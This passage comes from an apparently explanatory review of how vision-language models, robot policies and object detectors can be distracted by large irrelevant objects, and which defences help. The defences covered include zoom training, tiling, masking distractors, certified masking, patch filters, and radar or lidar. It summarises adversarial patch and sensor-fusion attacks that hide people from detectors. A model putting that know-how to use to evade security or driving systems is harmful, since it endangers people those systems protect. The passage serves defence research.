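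Another way to avoid the shared error is to let a different model choose the crop. Zhang and colleagues tried this with CLIP, the object detector YOLO and the segmentation model SAM. On TextVQA, these raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.6 points, compared with 7.4 for relative attention. But TextVQA involves reading text, which puts a detector trained on everyday objects at a disadvantage. A person detector might find intruders much better, although it could have its own weakness to distractors.

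### Models that learn to zoom

Some newer models choose where to zoom and can zoom several times before answering. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on careful inspection of the image.

The test uses three versions of each photograph, differing only in one tiny object, to distinguish looking from guessing. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. A model solves the set only if it answers correctly for all three versions. A model that ignores the object has the same probability of giving any particular answer for each version. Because the three correct answers are different, its chance of solving the set is at most 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 3.7%.

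The photographs are 24 to 108 megapixels, and the edited object covers a median of 0.0075% of the picture. The results below are for models that saw the photograph shrunk to one megapixel and zoomed views of at most one megapixel each. The token counts include everything a model read and wrote for all three versions.

| Model | Sets solved (%) | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no zoom | 2.2 | 4,000 |
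| Qwen3.5-9B, with zoom | 26.2 | 22,000 |
| DeepEyes | 2.9 | 13,000 |
| Mini-o3 | 18.9 | 59,000 |
| ZoomEye | 14.6 | 393,000 |
| ViRA-9B | 46.9 | 16,000 |
| ViRA-27B | 68.4 | 60,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, with zoom and maximum thinking | 59.6 | 71,000 |

Zooming helped Qwen3.5-9B a great deal but used more than five times as many tokens. DeepEyes was trained to zoom but solved no more sets than guessing would, and its answer could contradict the crop even when it had zoomed in on the right object. In the version with the TV remote, it zoomed in on the whole remote and then wrote that "the zoomed-in image confirms that the person is holding a smartphone." When the researchers showed it only that crop in a new conversation, it correctly answered "TV remote".

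Two other studies suggest that DeepEyes makes little use of its crops. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) examined questions that DeepEyes answered correctly only when it cropped. It still got most of them right when the crops were replaced with noise. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) found that, after the first crop, DeepEyes gave the crop only 0.7% of its attention weight, compared with 7.7% for the model developed in that study.

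Lin and colleagues trained ViRA on sets like these and gave extra credit for an answer when the model also got the other versions right. At the highest resolution, ViRA-9B scored 63.3% with this extra credit and 59.3% with a standard training method on the same data. At one megapixel, the standard method scored higher, at 50.2% against 46.9%. The improvement over untrained zooming therefore seems to come mostly from the contrasting photographs.

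These results don't show whether ViRA could find an intruder in an unknown location. Each question states where the object is, so the main difficulty is reading it. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) notes that most benchmark pictures have a single region to find, whereas a guard has to check everywhere.

The photographs also contain far more detail than a typical security camera records. Lin and colleagues kept only objects whose shorter side was at least 28 pixels at full resolution. The pedestrian at 40 m in the earlier example is 12.5 pixels wide, and zooming can't recover detail that the camera never captured. Strengthening attention to such a target may not help either. *InCue* (2026), which does this, made little difference when the target was so small that its tokens had already lost the necessary detail.

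### Inspecting every part of the picture

A fixed grid removes the need to decide where to look. The software cuts the frame into equal tiles and gives the model the same question for each one. A board can dominate its own tile, but it can't distract the model from an intruder in another tile.

A 4 × 4 grid divides a 1,920 by 1,080 frame into tiles of 480 by 270 pixels. The pedestrian at 40 m covers 0.026% of the frame but 0.41% of a tile, 16 times as much. A tile boundary would cut through her at about one in seven positions in the frame. Overlapping neighbouring tiles by the height of a distant person avoids this without adding tiles. People larger than the overlap may still be cut, but they are closer and should be easier to see in the full frame.

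The number of tokens that tiling adds depends on whether the software enlarges the tiles. Qwen3.5 uses one token per 32-by-32-pixel square, so the full frame takes about 2,000 tokens. Sixteen tiles at their original size add another 2,000 altogether, doubling the total. If the software enlarges every tile to the size of the full frame, the total is about 34,000 tokens, or 17 times the original. Adding one attention-guided crop at full-frame size instead brings the total to about 4,000, but finding the crop takes extra computation.

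More views also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each view of an empty yard causes one with probability f, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n views is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.1% and the system checks one frame a minute, or 1,440 a day, the full frame alone would cause about 1.4 false alarms a day. Adding one crop would raise this to about 2.9, and adding 16 tiles instead would raise it to about 24.

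The operator could require the same view to trigger an alarm in two consecutive frames. If errors were also independent from one frame to the next, the grid would cause about one false alarm every 40 days. But errors would often repeat, since a coat on a hook that looks like a person now will probably look like one a minute later. The operator could also miss a real intruder who leaves the view before the second frame.

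The true value of f for tiles could be much higher than 0.1%. Most tiles are empty, and VLMs often report people who aren't there, as Madinei and colleagues found with captions. In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) asked models to count objects in crowded pictures. When the right answer was zero, the models gave it only a third of the time. They often counted similar-looking objects instead. These pictures were chosen for their look-alikes, so an empty patch of tarmac should be easier. But tiling can remove the context that would show that a dark shape is a coat and not a person.

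A security system could require a higher confidence score for detections in a tile than for those in the full frame, much as Chen and colleagues' method for CLIP lowers the scores from crops. The system would then miss some faintly visible intruders.

Using the grid only when needed would save computing time. *VisionThink* (2025) trains a model to start with a reduced picture and request the full resolution if it can't answer. On two of the benchmarks, it answered at least 70% of questions from a picture a quarter of the original size. For a security camera, though, this has the same weakness as attention-guided cropping. A model that has missed the intruder because of the board may not request the full resolution. Checking a few tiles in every frame on a schedule would spread out the computation without relying on the model to decide when to look closer, but an intruder could go unnoticed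 until the right tile was checked.

A defence can also combine attention with a grid. For the high-resolution pictures in V\*, Zhang and colleagues divided each picture into blocks, computed relative attention within each block, and joined the maps before choosing one crop. This gave LLaVA-1.5 its 62.3%, compared with 47.6% when they computed attention over the whole picture. With InstructBLIP, the blocks helped one version of the method and hurt two others. A board in one block can't draw attention away from a target in another, but the final crop can still land on the board. Taking the best crop from every block would fix that but require more computation.

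### Large distractors in the tests

Only the prompt was tested on pictures with added distractors, but Bae and colleagues didn't report its effect on Idis-manual, the set in which they varied the distractor's size. The Waterbirds backgrounds are large but not irrelevant.

The cropping and zooming results come mainly from tests on small targets in photographs with no added distractors. Mundra and colleagues did test crowded scenes, which contained an average of 48 other objects of the same kind as the target. Cropping around the target's known location raised the average accuracy of 13 models from 39.5% to between 48% and 49%. Those distractors were similar to the target, unlike a large irrelevant object such as a billboard.

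Researchers could test these defences directly by adding a board to the photographs in V\* without covering the target, then comparing an attention-guided crop, a fixed grid and a crop at a random position. They would need to record whether each view contained the target and whether the model then reported it. If the board makes the attention-guided crop miss the target, a grid should help. If the crop contains the target but the model still answers wrongly, as DeepEyes did with the remote, choosing the right crop won't be enough.

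## Defences that mask the distractor or add sensors

If a board distracts a model, software can try to remove the board from the picture before the model sees it. Researchers have tested this mainly on robots. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, edit the camera images that a VLA receives, without retraining the VLA or using its parameters. Their method, BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), works like this:

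1. GPT-4o receives the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples. It lists the objects and background areas that are irrelevant to the task, and a segmentation program finds their pixels.
2. The software blurs one irrelevant object at a time, or adds noise to a background area, and measures how much the robot's planned movements change.
3. If the change reaches a threshold, an image editor erases the object and fills the gap with plausible surroundings. A background area gets a new, neutral colour instead.

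The change in step 2 is

Δ = (1 ÷ KT) × Σₖ Σₜ ‖aₖₜ − a′ₖₜ‖

where aₖₜ is the movement planned for step t in the k-th sampled plan, a′ₖₜ is the same movement after blurring, K is the number of plans and T the number of steps in each. The threshold for objects was 2 mm. If blurring an orange shifts the planned movements by 3 mm on average, the software erases the orange, but if blurring a cup shifts them by 1 mm, the cup stays. A first estimate from 60 other scenes had put the threshold at 5 mm, and the researchers lowered it after a few trials in their own toy kitchen, so a new site would probably need its own tuning.

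The tests of BYOVLA used a real robot arm, with five to seven ordinary objects added to the scene. Without the extra objects, Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials. Adding them lowered that rate by about 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it. OpenVLA put an aubergine in a pot in every trial without the extra objects and in about 60% of trials with them. BYOVLA raised the lower rate by 20 to 25 percentage points. The recovery may have been incomplete because GPT-4o often missed some of the irrelevant objects, such as silver lids on the stove.

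These tests are also some of the better evidence that ordinary objects can distract a robot. The added objects didn't change the path the arm had to take, so collisions probably explain much less of the loss than in Rasouli and colleagues' experiments. But Hancock and colleagues chose objects that weakened the models and didn't vary the objects' size.

### Erasing too much

Removing every irrelevant object worked less well for Octo than removing only those that affected its movements. In one trial, BYOVLA erased a towel, an orange and a doughnut, and the robot succeeded. A version without the sensitivity test also erased a knife and a cup, and the robot failed. Hancock and colleagues suspect that Octo had learned from cluttered scenes and that heavy editing made the picture unfamiliar. With OpenVLA, the two versions did about equally well.

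A follow-up, *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, replaces GPT-4o with a fixed rule. Its method, CGVD, erases objects that are on a list of likely distractors, such as forks and spatulas, while protecting the robot and the objects named in the instruction. In simulation, with 18 distractors that resembled the target, CGVD raised π0's success rate at putting a spoon on a towel from 43.0% to 77.5%.

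CGVD includes a check against confusing the target with a distractor. Suppose the segmentation program labels a spatula "spoon" with confidence 0.6 and "spatula" with 0.9. The software subtracts 0.9 from 0.6 to get −0.3, then multiplies 0.6 by 1 − 0.3. This lowers the spatula's score as a spoon to 0.42, and a real spoon should score higher. Without this check and a related one, success fell from 77.5% to 65.0% because the software sometimes erased the real target.

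The way the software fills the gap also matters. When it used a flat average colour instead of plausible surroundings, success was only 56.5%. On another task, putting a carrot on a plate, CGVD did consistently worse than no defence. The paper suggests that some clutter helped the model on that task, or that the editing disturbed the picture's geometry.

Two other methods keep a list of relevant objects and remove everything else. *CodeGraphVLP* (2026) blacks out every pixel that doesn't belong to an object needed for the current step. *LENS* redraws the scene with only the relevant objects, but in its VLA test it took the objects' locations from the simulator, which a real camera can't provide.

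Software that keeps only listed objects suits a robot whose task involves known items, such as a spoon and a towel. It is a poor fit for a security camera, which must capture the unexpected, because it deletes any intruder it has overlooked. Software that erases only listed distractors leaves that intruder in the picture.

Masking distractors can also erase an intruder. CGVD removes objects from the first frame, then pastes the cleaned background over the same areas in later frames, restoring only the robot arm. Used at a fence, it would paint over a man who walked in front of an erased board. Updating the edit in every frame would avoid this, but CGVD's first edit takes about 4.9 seconds, and BYOVLA's equivalent takes about two seconds plus up to three for GPT-4o.

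It is safer to run the vision model on both the original picture and the edited one, and raise the alarm if it reports a person in either. Erasing the board can then only add detections. This causes more false alarms, including any that result from the image editor filling the gap with something person-shaped.

### Masking half the picture

All these methods have to identify the distractor first. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *ObjectSeeker* by running an ordinary object detector on many masked copies of the picture, so that at least one copy leaves out the distractor wherever it is. They designed the method to defend against adversarial patches.

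ObjectSeeker places 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture at equal intervals. For each line, it blanks one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse, which makes 120 masked copies in total. It also runs the detector on the original picture and keeps all the boxes found there.

The software then removes duplicates. It discards a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the original picture. It groups the remaining boxes by overlap and merges each group into a single box.

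An attacker could try to exploit this step by using the patch to create a false box that makes the software discard a correct one. But the false box has to cover more than 60% of the correct one, so it usually still marks the object. The share of the object that the final box covers is greater than

(0.6 × B − E) ÷ G

where B is the area of the box from the masked copy, E is the area of the part of that box outside the object, and G is the area of the object's true box. If G is 100, B is 90 and E is 10, the final box covers more than 44% of the object, whatever the patch looks like.

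Xiang and colleagues call an object certified if, for every allowed position of the patch, the detector finds a box whose overlap with the object exceeds a chosen minimum in at least one copy of the image that masks the whole patch. In their main results the minimum is zero, so a box that covers only a sliver of a person counts. That would be enough for an alarm, but perhaps not for a car that has to steer around the person.

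The proof assumes a single patch that doesn't hide the whole object. The certificate holds only for the patch sizes and positions checked, although the software needs no information about either. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and it applies whatever the patch shows, including a blank board or a pasted elephant as well as an optimised pattern. The proof doesn't cover shadows or glare from a real board, which could affect the rest of the picture.

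The table gives the percentage of all labelled objects that were certified against a square patch covering 1% of the picture. With no patch present, the detectors, at the settings used, found 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% of those in COCO. "Far" means that the patch is more than a tenth of the picture's height or width away from the object, and "overlapping" means that the patch touches the object's box.

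| Detector and pictures | Far | Close | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN with Swin, VOC | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| YOLOR, VOC | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| Mask R-CNN with Swin, COCO | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

The first two columns matter most for the proposed attack. These are minimum rates, since a detector may well find an object that has no certificate. The rates for overlapping patches are low partly because the patch hides objects. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch, so it could cover them completely.

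ObjectSeeker only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, lowering YOLOR's average precision on VOC from 94.3% to 92.9%. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, because it runs the detector 121 times on every frame. With eight graphics cards and other optimisations, the researchers could process 25 VOC pictures a second.

Applying the same idea to a VLM would take 121 answers per frame. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate used earlier and one frame a minute, independent errors would cause about 164 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be lower, because the masked copies overlap heavily and their errors would tend to fall in the same frames. ObjectSeeker reduces the problem for detectors by requiring high confidence for detections in the masked copies, at least 0.8 for YOLOR on VOC.

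### When the distractor fills much of the frame

A mask that hides the whole distractor has to extend to an edge of the picture, leaving visible only a strip to the left of the distractor, to its right, above it or below it. Together, these four strips include everything outside the smallest upright rectangle that contains the distractor, so every mask that hides the distractor also hides any target inside that rectangle.

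For a rectangular board, the targets inside the rectangle are the ones standing in front of it, and there are more likely to be some when the board takes up more of the picture. A crane arm that crosses the frame diagonally covers few pixels, but its rectangle could be the entire frame, in which case the guarantee would not protect any targets. If one mask has to hide two separate boards, it also hides a target between them.

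Targets just outside the rectangle can also disappear, because the mask has to end at one of the 30 lines. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the vertical lines are about 62 pixels apart. The pedestrian at 40 m is 12.5 pixels wide, so if she stands close beside the board, the mask may cover her before it reaches the next line. More lines would help but would need more computation.

Masking a large distractor can also blank out most of the scene. If a centred board fills 80% of the frame's width and height, the strips left at the sides are at most 192 pixels wide, and those above and below are at most 108 pixels high. The pedestrian would fit, but a person close to the camera might not, and the detector would have to recognise either of them with little of the scene around them. The detectors in *ContextShift* missed many more objects in unfamiliar surroundings, though plain backgrounds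 did less harm.

In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the certified rates for patches that didn't overlap the object barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image. A larger patch has fewer positions that avoid the object, which may have helped keep the rates steady. The 3 m board would cover 10% of the image at about 6.6 m from the camera and 2% at 15 m, which is within the tested range.

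They also adapted the method to two patches of 0.5% each by combining pairs of masks. In 200 VOC pictures, it certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close to it and 5.1% when they overlapped it. The number of combinations grows rapidly with each additional patch, so the method would soon require too much computation in a cluttered yard.

### Filters that look for adversarial patches

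Other defences search the picture for anything that looks like an adversarial patch and remove it. Some look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or unusually dense detail. Others use a model trained to recognise patches, or one trained on normal pictures that flags whatever doesn't fit.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine such filters, using 13 attacks on 11 detectors, with patches meant to hide people. Average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with the best filter, NutNet. In a separate comparison against one type of patch, NutNet raised YOLOv3's score from 32.2% to 87.4%, while ObjectSeeker, a certified masking defence, raised it to 69.2%. A filter may therefore protect the system better than certified masking if the distractor is an optimised patch of a familiar kind.

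The filters helped much less against patches designed to look natural. GNAP and DM-NAP use image generators to make such patches, which might resemble a dog or a cartoon. The table shows average precision for detecting people.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
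| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

This is partly because the natural-looking patches did less damage to begin with, so the filters had less to recover. But SAC gained almost nothing against either natural-looking patch, compared with 12 to 18 points against the other two.

Zheng and colleagues think the filters fail on natural-looking patches because these differ from the patches used to train or design the filters. In support of this explanation, NAPGuard's score against DM-NAP on the test pictures rose from 71.4% to 85.7% after it was retrained on a larger variety of patches. Researchers had often attributed the failures to natural-looking patches having less fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues measured the detail and found little difference between these patches and the other kind.

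Retraining a filter is less promising against ordinary objects than against optimised patches. A filter trained on thousands of optimised patches that look like dogs may learn to detect some trace of the optimisation, but a lorry or a blank board has no such trace. A filter that learned to remove lorries would remove them from every picture, including those in which the lorry mattered. An advertisement with dense print might set off a filter that detects fine detail, but only by accident.

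Filters can also remove the target. PAD was one of the best filters in Zheng and colleagues' digital tests, but when they photographed 30 printed patches with a phone, it fell behind many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches. Larger patches were easier for the filters to locate, yet the detectors still did worse with them. These patches sit on the person, so a larger one probably hides more of the body, and removing the patch can't recover the hidden part.

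### A detector beside the VLM

Adding a second system can help even when its designers don't know what the distractor will be, as long as the two systems don't miss the same targets. Suppose a VLM and an object detector each miss 10% of intruders, and either can raise the alarm. If their misses are independent, the combined system misses 1% of intruders. If the detector misses half of the intruders that the VLM misses, the combined system misses 5%, and if they always fail together, it still misses 10%. The combined false alarm rate is roughly the sum of the two separate rates.

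The detector and the VLM may miss different intruders. A detector can report both the board and the man, while a VLM writing one sentence may mention only one of them. The models in *Distracted Robot* also often failed in different scenes from one another. But if the detector and the VLM use the same camera, both may miss the intruder when he covers too few pixels or when flare washes out the picture.

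The operator also has to decide how to combine the two systems' answers. Requiring the VLM to confirm the detector's alarms can reduce false alarms, but it increases the number of missed intruders. If each system independently missed 10% of intruders, the combination would miss 19%. A board that distracts the VLM would also cancel the detector's correct alarms. Giving the detector's results to the VLM as text has a similar weakness, because the VLM can still leave the man out of its answer.

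None of the experiments described here tested a detector alongside a VLM with a large irrelevant object in view, so we don't know how often both miss the same things.

### A second camera

A second camera in a different position can change the relative sizes of the pedestrian and the board in the image. The first camera is 40 m from the pedestrian and 15 m from the board, and the board covers 75 times as many pixels as she does. From a camera 20 m from her and 60 m from the board, the board covers 2,500 pixels and she covers 2,125. The second view should remove most of the distraction if the board's size causes it, but may not help much if the board's content does. Two cameras mounted side by side would capture almost the same image in either case.

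In *Fail2Drive*, driving models with six cameras didn't consistently handle irrelevant objects better than models with one. But a car's cameras mostly point in different directions, so they rarely give two good views of the same pedestrian. The models also differ in many other ways.

### Radar and lidar

A model's preference for large objects in pictures shouldn't affect radar or lidar directly. In many cars, however, a single network combines data from these sensors with the camera's, so an error from one sensor can affect the result.

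Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with five networks that combine camera and radar, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded drives. They used three kinds of disturbance for the radar and eight for the camera, including blur like that from a dirty lens and the distortion caused by an extra lens.

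Moderate disturbances to the camera images made both tasks fail badly, even with intact radar data. Disturbing the radar did less harm, especially to object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' strong dependence on the camera's detailed features and to the way they filter the sparser radar data. If radar has little influence on a network's output, disturbing it does little harm, but it also provides little help when the camera fails.

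These tests did not include distractors. Blur damages the whole picture, while a board leaves the pedestrian's pixels intact, so the size of the losses doesn't apply to distractors. The finding that adding a sensor to a network doesn't give the system an independent check still applies. The researchers recommend comparing the sensors' results with each other and estimating how reliable each sensor currently is.

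Combining sensors does not stop every attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that deceived a camera and a lidar together and evaded every fusion-based detector tested. The survey also describes a later attack that fooled camera, lidar and radar with a single object, and another that defeated systems combining camera and lidar by feeding false signals to the lidar alone.

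Those objects were designed for the purpose, and an ordinary board is much less likely to cause the same error in a VLM and a radar. It could still cause a different error in each at the same time. For instance, a large metal surface reflects radar strongly and may hide the weaker reflection from someone beside it.

A radar with its own alarm would avoid the problem of the shared network. Radar measures speed as well as distance, so its software can distinguish a walking man from a stationary board. It would be less useful against a man who stopped moving, and would also raise alarms for foxes and flapping tarpaulins. If the operator used the VLM to dismiss those false alarms, the board could again make the VLM miss the man.
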